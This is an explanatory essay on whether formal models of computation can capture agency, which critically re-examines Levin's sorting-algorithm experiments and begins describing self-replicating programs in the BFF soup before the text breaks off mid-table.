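# Can formal models of algorithms and machines capture agency? Surprising behaviour in simple programs and what it shows

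## What do algorithm, machine and agent mean here?

Agency is the capacity to act towards goals, and an agent is a system that has it. Computability theory, a branch of mathematics that dates from the 1930s, studies what a person can calculate by following rules. Biologists, psychologists and philosophers use formal models (mathematical descriptions of systems) based on this theory to describe cells, brains and whole animals, but they disagree about whether any such model can capture agency. The theoretical biologist Robert Rosen and the physicist Roger Penrose, among others, have argued that life or mind involves something no algorithm can do. The biologist Michael Levin argues instead that even very simple algorithms do more than our usual descriptions of them suggest. As evidence, he offers sorting programs that appear to have goals nobody wrote into them. Both positions are stated in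 words that have an everyday sense and a technical one, and much of the disagreement depends on which sense a writer means.

### Algorithms and Turing machines

An algorithm is a finite set of exact instructions that someone can follow without judgement. *Algorithms and the mathematical foundations of computer science* (Dean, 2016) gives carry addition, long division and Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers as familiar examples. Logicians call the same idea an "effective method", and *The Church-Turing Thesis* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 1997) sets four conditions for one. The instructions must be exact and finite in number. Following them without error must produce the result in a finite number of steps. A human must be able, at least in principle, to do the work with only paper and pencil. The work must require no insight, intuition or ingenuity.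 This last condition is the most important, but it is vague because the list doesn't define ingenuity.

In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed an exact notion to replace the vague one. At that time a "computer" was a clerk who did calculations by rote, and Turing began from what such a clerk does. The clerk writes symbols on squared paper, can distinguish only finitely many kinds of symbol, sees only a limited number of squares at once, and has finitely many "states of mind". The symbols in view and the current state of mind together determine what the clerk does next. A Turing machine keeps only these features. It consists of an unbounded tape of squares, a scanner that sits over one square at a time, a finite number of internal states, and a finite table of rules. For each combination of state and scanned symbol, the table gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the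 next state.

Here is the whole table for a machine that adds one to a binary number. It has one state, "carry", besides the halting state, and it starts with the scanner over the rightmost digit.

| State | Symbol scanned | Symbol to write | Move | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| carry | 1 | 0 | left | carry |
| carry | 0 | 1 | none | halt |
| carry | blank | 1 | none | halt |

Suppose the tape holds 1011, which is eleven. The machine scans a 1, writes 0 and moves left, leaving 1010. It scans another 1, writes 0 and moves left again, leaving 1000. Now it scans a 0, writes 1 and halts. The tape reads 1100, which is twelve. The third row is for numbers such as 111, where the carry runs off the left-hand end. If we changed that row so that the machine left blanks alone and kept moving left, it would never halt on the input 111. There is no general method for determining which Turing machines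 will halt (the halting problem).

Even this machine shows the difference between a program and its specification, which states what the program is meant to achieve. The specification is "add one", but the successive tapes, read as numbers, are eleven, ten, eight and twelve, so the value falls twice before it rises. No rule in the table specifies this initial fall, and someone who knew only the specification would have no reason to expect it. A different machine could add one without it. For similar reasons, Dean argues against equating an algorithm with any one Turing machine. A particular machine has a definite number of states, but it makes little sense to ask how many states Euclid's method has. When a program does something odd, we should therefore check whether the oddity belongs to the algorithm or to one way of writing it down.

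### The Church-Turing thesis and its physical namesake

The Church-Turing thesis is the claim that a Turing machine can compute every mathematical function that a person could calculate by an effective method. The logician Alonzo Church independently reached an equivalent claim in 1936, for functions of positive integers, using a different definition based on repeated substitution of symbols. Turing proved that the two definitions pick out the same functions. Every later attempt at an exact definition has picked out those functions too, and many logicians regard this convergence as strong evidence for the thesis. It is not conclusive, because equivalent definitions could all share one mistake. Turing's analysis of the clerk gives more direct support. If the features it identifies are the essential features of calculating by rote, then a Turing machine can do any such calculation. Turing thought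 that this premise could be defended only by appeal to intuition, and described the status of a closely related thesis as "something between a theorem and a definition".

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* explains that Turing machines compute only a tiny portion of the functions from whole numbers to whole numbers. One can list all Turing machine programs in order (first, second, third and so on), but there are too many functions to list this way. It is therefore coherent to suggest that an organism does something uncomputable, though whether any organism does is a separate question.

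The Church-Turing thesis concerns what a human being can calculate by following rules, so it does not answer that question or imply anything about what rivers, cells or brains can do. A much stronger claim often goes by the same name. In 1985 the physicists David Deutsch and Stephen Wolfram separately proposed versions of a physical thesis, which in its usual modern form holds that a universal Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system to any desired accuracy. A universal machine can read another machine's rule table from its tape and do whatever that machine would do. The thesis refers to accuracy because many physical quantities seem to vary continuously, while a Turing machine works in discrete steps. Neither Turing nor Church asserted this physical thesis. In *The Physical Church–Turing Thesis*, Piccinini (2011) likewise separates the mathematical thesis, which the original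 arguments support, from "bold" physical versions on which a Turing machine can compute anything that a physical system can do.

The agreement among many definitions of rule-following is evidence for the first thesis but not the second, because a machine might in principle do something that no rule-follower could. An imaginary machine could perform its first step in one moment, its second in half a moment, its third in a quarter, and so on. After two moments it would have performed infinitely many steps, and it could then solve the halting problem for any Turing machine we choose. Nobody knows how to build such a machine. In a more physical example, the mathematicians Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards showed in 1981 that waves obeying the ordinary three-dimensional wave equation can start from computable conditions and then behave in a way that no Turing machine can approximate. We don't know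 whether the starting conditions in their proof ever occur in nature, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the physical thesis as an open question.

*Is Every Cognitive Phenomenon Computable?* (Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands, 2026) says that if a Turing machine can represent every cognitive mechanism, no conceptual space is left for agency, and calls this a direct consequence of the Church-Turing thesis. That does not follow from the 1936 thesis. The "if" clause is a version of the physical thesis, restricted to minds, and Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands think it may be false.

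### Three meanings of agency

The definition of an agent is less settled than that of an algorithm. According to *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025), most definitions describe an entity that acts independently and influences its surroundings in pursuit of goals, but they differ on how much intention, purpose and autonomy it needs. Many also use terms they don't define, such as "goal" and "action". Most uses of "agent" fit one of three meanings.

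In the cybernetic sense, an agent is a system that reaches a target state and returns to it after a disturbance. This meaning comes from cybernetics, the mid-twentieth-century study of control and feedback. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) uses a somewhat fuller definition from earlier work by Barandiaran and colleagues, in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and selects its outputs based on its inputs to pursue that goal.

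The organisational meaning also requires that an agent's goal come from its need to maintain its own existence. The standard example is a living cell, whose chemical reactions build the membrane that holds them together. Biologists call this arrangement autopoiesis. A cell can fail to maintain itself and fall apart, so some conditions are good for it and others bad, regardless of what an observer thinks. The school of thought that Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands label bioenactivism finds the root of agency in this self-maintenance. Which things count as agents in this sense is a separate question. Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025) point out in *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* that Levin has extended agency to memories, on the grounds that a traumatic memory can maintain itself in the brain against a person's efforts to suppress it.

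The third meaning is the philosopher's traditional one: an agent acts on beliefs and desires. The philosopher List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, defines beliefs as representations of what things are like, and desires as representations of a state to bring about or as a ranking of such states. Adlam and colleagues make a more exacting demand. Their agent must build a model of the world, use the model to work out the likely consequences of alternative actions, and be able to perform reliably the action with the highest expected utility. For an action *i* that is

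E<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>j</sub> p<sub>j</sub> U<sub>j</sub>,

where p<sub>j</sub> is the probability of outcome *j* if the agent takes that action and U<sub>j</sub> is how much the agent values that outcome. In their example someone decides whether to walk to campus. Exercise is worth +5 and getting wet −10, so walking is worth −5 in rain and +5 in dry weather. With a 0.8 chance of rain the expected utility of walking is 0.8 × (−5) + 0.2 × 5 = −3, and the person should take the bus if the bus scores better than that. Nobody supposes that people do this sum in their heads. What Adlam and colleagues take from it is the structure, in which the agent tries out several actions on copies of the same model before it performs one.

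These meanings give different verdicts on the same three systems.

| Meaning of agency | Thermostat | Bacterium | Chess program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches a target despite disturbance | yes | yes | yes |
| Acts to keep itself in existence | no | yes | no |
| Acts on beliefs and desires | no, unless we are generous | no | disputed |

The thermostat is the usual test case. It turns the heating on when an open window cools the room, which is enough for agency in the cybernetic sense, and Russell and Norvig's textbook on artificial intelligence counts it as an agent of the simplest kind. Others require more, even for minimal agency. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) classes the thermostat as a "delegated system" and not as an agent, because it compares the temperature with a set value without weighing what the situation means. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides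 a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) reaches a similar verdict. It also concludes that behaviour alone cannot settle whether a system is an agent, since a system may be unable to show what it can do, as when a person's body cannot carry out an action that the brain intends. According to *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, the verdict depends on where we draw the thermostat's boundary and what we take its goal to be. If the boundary includes the householder who sets the dial, the goal looks like the householder's. The thermostat more clearly fails to be an agent in the organisational sense, because it does not fall apart when it lets the room freeze.

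A bacterium such as *E. coli* swims in straight runs broken by random tumbles. It tumbles less often when the sugar concentration is rising, so it drifts towards food. Without food it eventually dies, so this behaviour counts as agency under both the cybernetic and the organisational meanings. But no known mechanism in the cell tries out alternative actions on a model of its surroundings, so the bacterium fails the conditions that Adlam and colleagues set.

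The chess program works towards checkmate whatever the opponent replies, so it passes the cybernetic test, but winning doesn't help keep the computer running. A typical program stores the position, tries moves on copies of it, scores the results and plays the move with the best score. Within the game, this looks very much like the beliefs and desires that Adlam and colleagues ask for. List disagrees, using a test derived from Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance" (explaining a system by attributing beliefs and desires to it). We could equally describe the program as a fixed function that takes each position to the next, with no mention of choice, so List concludes that calling it a choice-making agent is an over-interpretation. List says the same of the thermostat, where the argument is hard to resist because one line describes everything the device does.

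The argument is weaker for chess. Nobody could write out the full function from positions to moves, so in practice we state it by citing the scoring rule. List allows that someone might then say we have not really eliminated the language of choice.

Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands use "agency" more strictly than in any row of the table. They accept that self-preserving systems show goal-directed behaviour, but they count this as mechanism and reserve "agency" for a mind that to some degree decides its own course. They argue that if every cognitive process is computable, our experience of agency must be false. List would reply that a system can have real alternatives when we describe it as an agent, even if a more detailed description of its parts allows only one outcome.

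### Three claims to keep apart

Writers who say that computation misses something about agency may be making any of three claims.

1. **Some agents do things that no Turing machine can compute.** Evidence for this would be a well-tested physical theory on which some process is uncomputable, together with signs that organisms make use of that process; a record of behaviour would not be enough, because a Turing machine can reproduce any finite record from a stored list.
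2. **A computation can reproduce an agent's behaviour without being an agent.** Evidence for this would be a program that matched an agent's behaviour but lacked something that we had independent reason to think agency requires.
3. **A formal model, though correct, does not tell us everything the system will do.** Evidence for this would be a system whose rules we know completely and whose behaviour we still cannot work out without running it, or a proof that no general method answers some question about it.

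A universal Turing machine computes only what Turing machines can compute, yet no algorithm can decide, for every input, whether it will halt. Surprising behaviour in a program is therefore not evidence that the program is doing something uncomputable.

The plausibility of the second claim depends heavily on what agency means. If an agent is anything that reaches its target despite disturbance, a program that does so in the same surroundings is an agent, and the claim is nearly false by definition. If an agent must keep itself in existence, a simulated bacterium is a poor candidate, since its simulated feeding does not sustain the computer that runs it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the related point that being able to model a river with a program does not imply that the river computes.

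The first claim is the boldest, but it may explain less than its supporters hope. Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands conjecture that living things exploit some uncomputable process, which would mean that mechanical causes don't fully determine what they do, leaving room for decisions. But an uncomputable process can still be deterministic, as are the waves that Pour-El and Richards described. Radioactive decay, which Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands take as an example of uncomputability in nature, may well have no determining cause, but an atom that decays at random does not make a decision. Someone who showed that a cell relied on either kind of process would still have to explain how that process helps the cell to act.

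## Do sorting algorithms pursue goals that nobody programmed?

Levin's best-known evidence that simple programs do more than we think comes from sorting algorithms, which put a jumbled list in order. Most take only a few lines of code. In *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis* (*Adaptive Behavior*, 2024), Zhang, Goldstein and Levin altered three of them and looked for behaviour that nobody had programmed. They report that a list sometimes becomes less ordered on its way to being sorted, and that for two of the three algorithms this effect grows when some elements are broken. They also report that when elements following different rules share a list, those with the same rule gather together for a while, although this isn't written into any rule.

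Morphogenesis is the process by which cells build a body of the right shape. If a tadpole's eyes, nostrils and mouth start out in the wrong places, they move to the right ones as it turns into a frog. A biologist who sees cells solve a problem like this can always suspect an undiscovered mechanism, so Zhang and colleagues wanted a system in which no mechanism could be hidden. They use "goal" only in the cybernetic sense.

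### The experiments

A textbook sorting program has one controller that has access to the whole list and moves the numbers. Cell-view sorting has no controller, and each number is a "cell" that runs its own copy of a rule at the same time as all the others, using what it can detect from its place in the row. Each cell follows one of three rules, called its algotype, which never changes during a run.

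- Under the bubble rule, a cell compares its value with those of its two neighbours. It swaps with the left neighbour if that neighbour's value is larger, or with the right neighbour if that one's value is smaller.
- Under the insertion rule, a cell has access to everything on its left but can swap only with its left neighbour. It does so if that neighbour's value is larger and the cells to its left are already in order.
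- Under the selection rule, a cell has a target position, which at first is the far left for every cell. If the cell now in that position has a larger value, the two trade places, however far apart they are. If it has a smaller value, the target moves one position to the right.

Zhang and colleagues used lists of 100 cells in random order and generally repeated each experiment 100 times. All three rules sorted the list. In some runs, the researchers added "frozen" cells to represent damage. An immovable frozen cell stays where it is, while a movable one never starts a swap but its neighbours can move it. None of the rules checks whether a swap has worked. In other runs, the researchers randomly gave each cell one of two or three algotypes, and these mixed lists also ended up completely sorted.

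Three measures carry most of the results. Write V<sub>i</sub> for the value of the cell in position *i*, T<sub>i</sub> for its algotype and N for the number of cells. Sortedness is the share of cells whose value is larger than their left neighbour's, with the first cell always counted as in order:

S = (number of cells with V<sub>i</sub> > V<sub>i−1</sub>, plus 1) / N.

Delayed gratification compares a fall in sortedness with the rise that follows it:

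D = (rise − fall) / fall.

Aggregation is the share of cells that have the same algotype as their left neighbour:

A = (number of cells with T<sub>i</sub> = T<sub>i−1</sub>) / N.

### Delayed gratification

The psychologist William James observed in 1890 that a magnet never goes round a piece of wood to reach another magnet, whereas Romeo will go round a wall to reach Juliet. Zhang and colleagues treat this ability to move away from a goal now for a later gain as a mark of intelligence, and they looked for it in the sorting curves. These are their averages for cell-view sorting.

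| Frozen cells | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D, bubble | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.37 |
| D, insertion | 1.10 | 1.13 | 1.15 | 1.19 |

Selection sort showed no clear trend. The authors recognise that a process moving at random would also backtrack sometimes, so they rely on the increase from left to right to conclude that bubble and insertion sort backtrack more when they meet defective cells.

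But the scores are already well above zero in the first column, where no cells are frozen. Bubble sort scores about two-thirds of what it scores with three frozen cells, and insertion sort more than nine-tenths. Levin described the result differently in a conversation with the mathematician David Spivak on the Thoughtforms Life Podcast. He said that the curve for classic bubble sort is "normally" monotonic (it never falls) and that the list de-sorts itself when one number is broken.

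The list 2, 4, 1, 3 shows that this is wrong. Only the 1 is smaller than its left neighbour, so three of the four cells count as in order and sortedness is 3/4. The bubble rule can swap the 4 and the 1, which is also the first swap in textbook bubble sort. This gives 2, 1, 4, 3, where both the 1 and the 3 are smaller than their left neighbours, so sortedness falls to 2/4. Swapping the 2 and the 1, then the 4 and the 3, raises it to 4/4. The fall was 1/4 and the rise 2/4, so D = 1. That is higher than any of the averages for bubble sort in the table, even though no cells were frozen.

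Whether the list moved away from its goal when it went from 2, 4, 1, 3 to 2, 1, 4, 3 depends on how we measure disorder. Another common measure counts inversions, which are pairs of numbers, neighbours or not, that stand in the wrong order. The first list has three: 2 before 1, 4 before 1, and 4 before 3. The second has only two, because 4 no longer comes before 1, so by this measure the list made progress.

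The same is true of every swap that the bubble and insertion rules can make. When two neighbours in the wrong order trade places, every other number stays on the same side of both, so only the swapped pair changes order. Each swap therefore removes exactly one inversion, and the count can never rise, with or without frozen cells.

Sortedness can fall because it depends only on neighbours. When two cells trade places, each gets a new neighbour on its outer side, and both new pairs may be in the wrong order. This happens when both outer neighbours' values lie between the two being swapped, as 2 and 3 lie between 1 and 4. In a shuffled list, about one possible swap in six is of this kind.

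The published swap counts are consistent with this. A list of 100 numbers has 4,950 pairs, and a random shuffle puts half of them, on average 2,475, in the wrong order. If every swap removes one of these inversions, a run should take about 2,475 swaps, and detours would raise that number. Zhang and colleagues report averages of 2,448.8 for bubble cells, 2,482.8 for insertion cells and 2,476.0 for a mixture of the two, all within the range that chance would produce over 100 runs.

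A defender of the study could correctly reply that one can always find some measure by which a successful process never retreats. Romeo gets steadily closer to Juliet if we count the steps he still has to walk, even while he is heading away from her to get round the wall. But that count already includes the detour. Measured in a straight line, he does move away from her, and this is what makes his behaviour interesting. Like the straight-line distance, the inversion count ignores obstacles, since it equals the smallest number of neighbour swaps that would sort the list if nothing were frozen. The bubble and insertion rules never increase it, so by James's test they behave like the magnet.

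Selection sort needs a separate check because it can swap distant cells. A cell's target position is never to its right, so each swap moves a smaller value left and a larger value right. This removes the inversion between the two cells, plus two more for every cell between them whose value also lies between theirs. Every swap therefore reduces the number of inversions here too, even when it lowers sortedness. In 3, 4, 1, 2, for example, the 1 can swap with the 3 to give 1, 4, 3, 2, which lowers sortedness from 3/4 to 2/4 and inversions from four to three.

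For this rule, however, a more natural measure of distance than neighbour swaps is the fewest exchanges between any two cells that would finish the sort. By that measure, a selection cell can make things worse. The list 4, 3, 2, 1 needs two exchanges (4 with 1, and 3 with 2), but if the 3 first jumps to the far left, giving 3, 4, 2, 1, the list needs three. So selection sort sometimes moves further from sorted order in a meaningful sense, but it does so with nothing in its way. This looks more like waste than foresight, since cell-view selection needed about 11 times as many swaps as the textbook version.

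The rise in D from 0.24 to 0.37 as frozen cells are added remains unexplained. The arithmetic does rule out one explanation, that bubble cells back away from the goal in order to get past an obstacle. The formula also divides by the size of the fall, so D can go up because the falls have become shallower, which would mean less backtracking. A useful baseline would be to cut a list into separate pieces where the frozen cells would have been and sort each piece alone. If D rose by the same amount there, the increase would not be a response to damage.

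### Going round a frozen cell

Bubble cells don't retreat to get round an obstacle, and they cannot get past an immovable cell at all. They move only by swapping with their neighbours, so to reach the other side they would have to swap with the immovable cell itself. The cells on either side of it therefore sort themselves separately.

Zhang and colleagues count an error wherever a cell's value is smaller than its left neighbour's. A sorted piece contains no errors, so errors can occur only where a piece meets a frozen cell. Each frozen cell has two sides, so one frozen cell allows at most two errors, two allow at most four, and three allow at most six.

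We can also calculate the average number of errors. If the piece to the left of a frozen cell has L cells, then after sorting, the largest of them stands next to the frozen cell, and there is an error unless the frozen value is larger. Since the values were shuffled, these L cells and the frozen cell are all equally likely to have the largest value, so the chance of an error is L/(L + 1). With 50 cells in the piece, that is 50/51. The same reasoning applies on the right. Averaging over every possible position of a single frozen cell in a list of 100 gives 1.90 errors. With two or three frozen cells, the pieces are shorter but the method is the same.

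| Immovable frozen cells | Most errors possible | Average if the pieces sort separately | Average reported for bubble cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.90 | 1.91 |
| 2 | 4 | 3.67 | 3.72 |
| 3 | 6 | 5.35 | 5.37 |

The calculation assumes that the frozen cells are in random places and that nothing ever gets past them. It reproduces the reported results almost exactly, so they can be explained without any unprogrammed problem-solving.

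Selection cells can jump over a frozen cell, and they do better, with 1.0, 1.96 and 2.91 errors. This is close to the best possible result, since one cell stuck in the wrong place leaves exactly one error beside it even when all the others are in perfect order. An illustration in the paper shows a cell that cannot take the third position and takes the fourth instead. Sortedness dips and then recovers. This is the nearest thing in the study to going round an obstacle, but the selection rule already has a cell try the next position when a move is blocked. Selection is also the only rule for which delayed gratification showed no clear relation to the number of frozen cells.

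In the talk with Spivak on the Thoughtforms Life Podcast, Levin said that a list with one number glued down will still sort perfectly. The paper reports this only for bubble cells, and only when other cells can still move the frozen one, so it is not glued down. The list sorts in this case because either cell in an out-of-order pair can start the swap, so if one is frozen, the other does it. An error can remain only where two frozen cells are next to each other.

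Three frozen cells can form at most two such pairs, so a finished sort can have at most two errors. But for the other movable results, Zhang and colleagues report an average of 2.64 errors. Their published rule cannot produce this number, so either the program differs from its description or some runs stopped before the sort was complete. The code is public, so someone could check which explanation is right.

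Some of the robustness is real, since all three cell-view rules left fewer errors than their textbook versions when cells were frozen. The movable case suggests one reason may be that two cells share responsibility for each swap. An engineer might well want that property, and it doesn't require the program to pursue a goal.

### Why cells with the same rule gather together

Clustering is the result that Levin talks about most. Aggregation is about 0.5 at the start of a mixed run, because two algotypes assigned at random match about half the time. It rises during the sort, then returns to 0.5 at the end, because the cells are in order of value and value is unrelated to algotype. Zhang and colleagues compared these runs with a control in which both "algotypes" were the same algorithm. They also ran mixed lists with repeated values, using ten cells for each number from 1 to 10.

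| Mixture | Peak aggregation | Peak in the control | Peak with repeated values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bubble and selection | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Bubble and insertion | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Selection and insertion | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.71 |

Labels that make no difference should give an average aggregation of 0.5, but the control peaks are higher because each is the highest value in a run that passes through many arrangements. In a random arrangement of 100 cells, aggregation typically differs from 0.5 by about 0.05. The highest value among ten unrelated arrangements would be about 0.58 on average, and among a hundred it would be about 0.63. The control peaks are in this range.

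So the right baseline for 0.72 is 0.65, not 0.5. The excess is then 0.07 for bubble and selection, 0.04 for bubble and insertion, and 0.12 for selection and insertion. The true effect may be larger, because the peaks for the mixed lists may come from a curve averaged over all the runs, which would be much less noisy than single runs. The paper doesn't make clear which it used. The control curve stays near 0.5 throughout while the others climb well above it, so the clustering is real, though its size is uncertain.

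Zhang and colleagues offer an ordinary explanation. Some rules move cells to their places faster than others. The fast cells arrive first and end up side by side, then the slow ones arrive and split them up. An example with four cells shows how this works. Let S mark a selection cell and B a bubble cell, and suppose that the selection cells finish before the bubble cells begin.

| List | What happens next | Neighbouring pairs that match |
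|---|---|---|
| 4B 3S 2B 1S | 3 jumps to the far left | 0 of 3 |
| 3S 4B 2B 1S | 1 jumps to the far left | 1 of 3 |
| 1S 4B 2B 3S | 3 jumps to the second place | 1 of 3 |
| 1S 3S 2B 4B | 2 swaps with its neighbour 3 | 2 of 3 |
| 1S 2B 3S 4B | the list is sorted | 0 of 3 |

The algotypes gather and separate again, and no cell has responded to another's algotype at any point.

The runs with repeated values test this account. If ten cells all have the value 5, they can end up in any order within their group, so clusters that form during sorting can last. They lasted in the two mixtures that included selection cells, where final aggregation was 0.65 with bubble cells and 0.70 with insertion cells. In the mixture of bubble and insertion cells, which need about the same number of swaps, aggregation peaked 13 percent of the way through. The authors accept that differing efficiency can explain this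 pattern. If it does, the selection cells should also be at the front of each group of equal values, which the authors could check from their recorded runs.

Speed measured in swaps can't fully explain the clustering, because bubble and insertion cells also cluster slightly. Timing may explain the rest. An insertion cell doesn't move until everything to its left is in order, so early in the run many insertion cells stay in place while the bubble cells move.

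Levin draws a bolder conclusion. In a January interview on tim.blog (2026), he called clustering a "side quest" and an intrinsic motivation, like what a schoolchild does when the teacher leaves some free time. Repeated values matter to this reading because they are supposed to show how strongly the cells would cluster if sorting did not pull them apart. Levin told Spivak on the Thoughtforms Life Podcast that the cells then clump "way more". The table shows that repeated values changed how long the clusters lasted, but the peak is lower in two of the three mixtures and only 0.02 higher in the third. The paper says that the final values for both mixtures with selection cells are higher than the highest values without repeats, but for bubble and selection cells the final value is 0.65 and the highest value without repeats is 0.72.

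In the same conversation, Levin defined a goal as a state that a system has some ability to return to when something pushes it away. In a finished list with repeated values, we can break up a cluster by swapping a bubble 5 with a selection 5. The list is still in order, so no rule makes any cell move, and the cluster stays broken. Clustering is therefore not a goal at the end of a run by Levin's definition. Sorted order is a goal, because if we swap a 5 with an 8, the cells will put them back.

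The answer is less obvious in the middle of a run. Someone could shuffle the algotypes halfway through and see whether clusters form again, but Zhang and colleagues report no such test. New clusters would not settle the question, because a difference in speed would also produce them as long as there was sorting left to do. A better experiment would slow the selection cells to the same rate of progress as the others. If the clustering then disappeared, speed would be the cause.

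### Do the cells prefer predictable neighbours?

In the Thoughtforms Life Podcast's *Karl Friston, Adam Goldstein, and Michael Levin discuss active inference and algorithms*, Levin asked the neuroscientist Karl Friston whether cells might end up beside others of their kind because such neighbours are more predictable. Friston's free energy principle describes self-organising systems as if they were minimising surprise, and he thought such an explanation could be given. Each cell senses its neighbours' numbers and broadcasts its own, and a neighbour that runs the same algorithm would be easier to predict.

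The rules offer little support for this idea. A bubble cell keeps no record of its neighbours' past behaviour and responds only to their values, so it would treat a predictable neighbour and an unpredictable one the same way. Friston said that the principle only describes systems that self-organise, and that talk of inference or purpose is an optional way to present the mathematics. His first suggestion was more modest. He proposed finding an energy function, a single quantity that the process always reduces. The number of inversions works for sorting. The example Friston offered on the spot, the sum of squared differences between neighbours, does not work, because a list in reverse order scores as low as a sorted one.

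Goldstein made a different proposal in the same discussion, that the list as a whole may tend to minimise the length of its description. As cells cluster, one can describe the list more briefly, for instance by saying that the first five cells have one algotype and the next three the other. But clustering consists of longer runs of one algotype, so it automatically shortens the description, and the shorter description does not explain it. The saving also disappears in lists without repeated values, where the algotypes end up as mixed as they began. Levin doubted that anybody needs the list of algotypes by the end. Goldstein answered that only an observer who assumes the list has stopped moving can say so.

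Levin told tim.blog that clustering might amount to free computation, since the program takes no extra steps to produce it, though he said he did not yet know whether "free compute" is the right description. His point is fair as far as the number of steps goes, because lists that mixed two sorting rules needed no more swaps than the slower rule needed alone. He also suggested that aliens might see a clustering algorithm that happens to sort. But if they watched a list with no repeated values to the end, they would see a poor clustering algorithm, because it breaks up the clusters it forms.

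### Are these still the classical algorithms?

The podcaster Brett Hall makes a different criticism of the study in his March 2026 episode *Reaction to Michael Levin Part 3*. A listener, vladiim, summarised it online in *Has anyone critically examined Michael Levin's sorting algorithm claims?* The argument is that once each number moves independently by local rules, the subject is a new system of many interacting parts rather than the original sorting algorithm, and researchers have known for decades that such systems produce unexpected patterns. One example is John Conway's Game of Life, from 1970, in which cells on a grid switch on and off by a simple local rule.

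This is right about clustering. A textbook sorting program has one rule and one controller, so there are no algotypes to cluster. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they removed the controller and that mixed lists are impossible with it. In the interview with tim.blog, however, Levin introduced the result as a discovery about short programs that people have studied for some 80 years and apparently never watched closely. A listener could easily conclude that ordinary sorting code clusters its data.

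The objection does not rule out delayed gratification, because the textbook versions of bubble and insertion sort showed the same upward trend in it when cells were frozen. The arithmetic of inversions does weaken that finding, and it applies equally to both versions.

The authors could also accept Hall's point and still defend the work. They write that there is "no magic here" and that everything the cells do follows from the rules. They argue that nobody expected the clustering despite knowing the rules, and that people who build systems from many parts need ways to find such regularities in advance. Clustering is a fair if modest example of the third claim distinguished earlier, that we can have a correct formal model of a system without knowing everything the system will do. It does not establish the "beginnings of minimal agency" that the authors also claim.

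The new programs may be useful to biologists because they are new. Zhang and colleagues say that no existing theory predicts what will happen if an experimenter mixes stem cells from two flatworm species with differently shaped heads in one body. By analogy with the mixed lists, they suggest that the cells would form a patchwork of islands, each with the identity of one species, even without special molecules for sticking to their own kind. In the programs, they also mixed cells that sorted in opposite directions. Those lists settled into a stable, partly sorted order, with final sortedness of 42.5, 73.7 or 38.3 percent depending on the pair of rules, and bubble cells prevailed over both of the other types. Experiments would have to show whether living tissue does anything similar, but a patchwork would be interesting whatever we called its cause.

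### Later work

Nobody appears to have published work that independently replicates the numbers or reanalyses the data. *Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis*, an interactive web page by someone outside the laboratory, lets visitors watch versions of the frozen-cell and clustering experiments but does not test the results. The 2024 study is still the only one on sorting among the foundational papers in The Levin Lab's *Peer-Reviewed Papers*.

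Levin told tim.blog that the group is developing ways to detect, encourage and suppress such side effects, and is studying whether they are tied to a program's main task, so that interfering with one would disturb the other. The explanation from speed suggests that clustering is not tied to sorting in this way. If different rates of progress cause clustering, making the rates equal would suppress it, and the list would still end up sorted.

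## Does surprising behaviour in other simple programs survive a control experiment?

In the sorting study, much of the peak in clustering also appeared in a control where both algotypes followed the same rule. Other simple programs have produced more striking surprises. Strings of random computer code have turned into programs that copy themselves, and mathematical models of the genes in a cell have passed a version of Pavlov's test for learning. Researchers have compared both results with simpler processes. The comparison overturned part of the original explanation for the self-copying programs, but it leaves much unresolved about the gene models.

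### How random code came to copy itself

In Tierra, a simulation from the early 1990s, short programs copy themselves within a shared memory, and some evolve into "parasites" that exploit the others. Avida, a later system, is similar but gives extra running time to programs that also perform certain calculations. Researchers started both systems with a hand-written self-replicator, so neither could show how the first one might arise. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) looked for self-replicators arising in a "soup" of random programs with no fitness function, which is a rule that scores programs and favours the better ones.

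The main language was BFF, an extension of Brainfuck, a deliberately minimal language. A BFF program is a string of 64 bytes. Each byte can take 256 values, ten of which are instructions. Zero is used to end loops, and the other values do nothing when the computer reaches them. The instructions use two movable markers called heads, and they act on the same string that contains them, so a program can overwrite itself.

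| Instruction | Effect |
|---|---|
| `<` and `>` | move head 0 one byte left or right |
| `{` and `}` | move head 1 one byte left or right |
| `-` and `+` | lower or raise the byte at head 0 by one |
| `.` | copy the byte at head 0 to head 1 |
| `,` | copy the byte at head 1 to head 0 |
| `[` | if the byte at head 0 is zero, jump forward to the matching `]` |
| `]` | if the byte at head 0 is not zero, jump back to the matching `[` |

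The soup usually held 131,072 programs. In each round, or epoch, the computer picked random pairs, joined each pair into one 128-byte string and ran it from the first byte. It stopped when the program ended or after reading 8,192 characters. Then it cut the string in half and put both halves back in the soup. In most runs it also changed a few bytes at random.

One self-replicator that arose this way begins with `[[{.>]-]` and ends with the same characters in reverse, `]-]>.{[[`. The characters in between don't matter. The loop `[{.>]` does the copying. Both heads start at byte 1.

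1. `{` moves head 1 one place to the left, which takes it round to the far end of the string, byte 128.
2. `.` copies byte 1 to byte 128.
3. `>` moves head 0 to byte 2.
4. `]` sends the computer back to the start of the loop, because byte 2 is not zero.

The next pass copies byte 2 to byte 127, and the one after that copies byte 3 to byte 126. After 64 passes, the right half of the string is a mirror image of the left half. This program reads the same in both directions, so its mirror image is a working copy. The other program could have been anything, since none of its instructions run. If the pair had been joined in the opposite order, the other program would have run first and might have destroyed the replicator.

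Agüera y Arcas and colleagues compressed the soup to find out when replicators had taken over, because a soup full of copies compresses far better than random bytes, which hardly compress. In 40 percent of 1,000 runs, copies came to dominate a soup of unrelated programs within 16,000 epochs. The researchers then varied the conditions and did 1,000 runs of each variation.

| Starting soup | Epochs | Runs in which copies took over |
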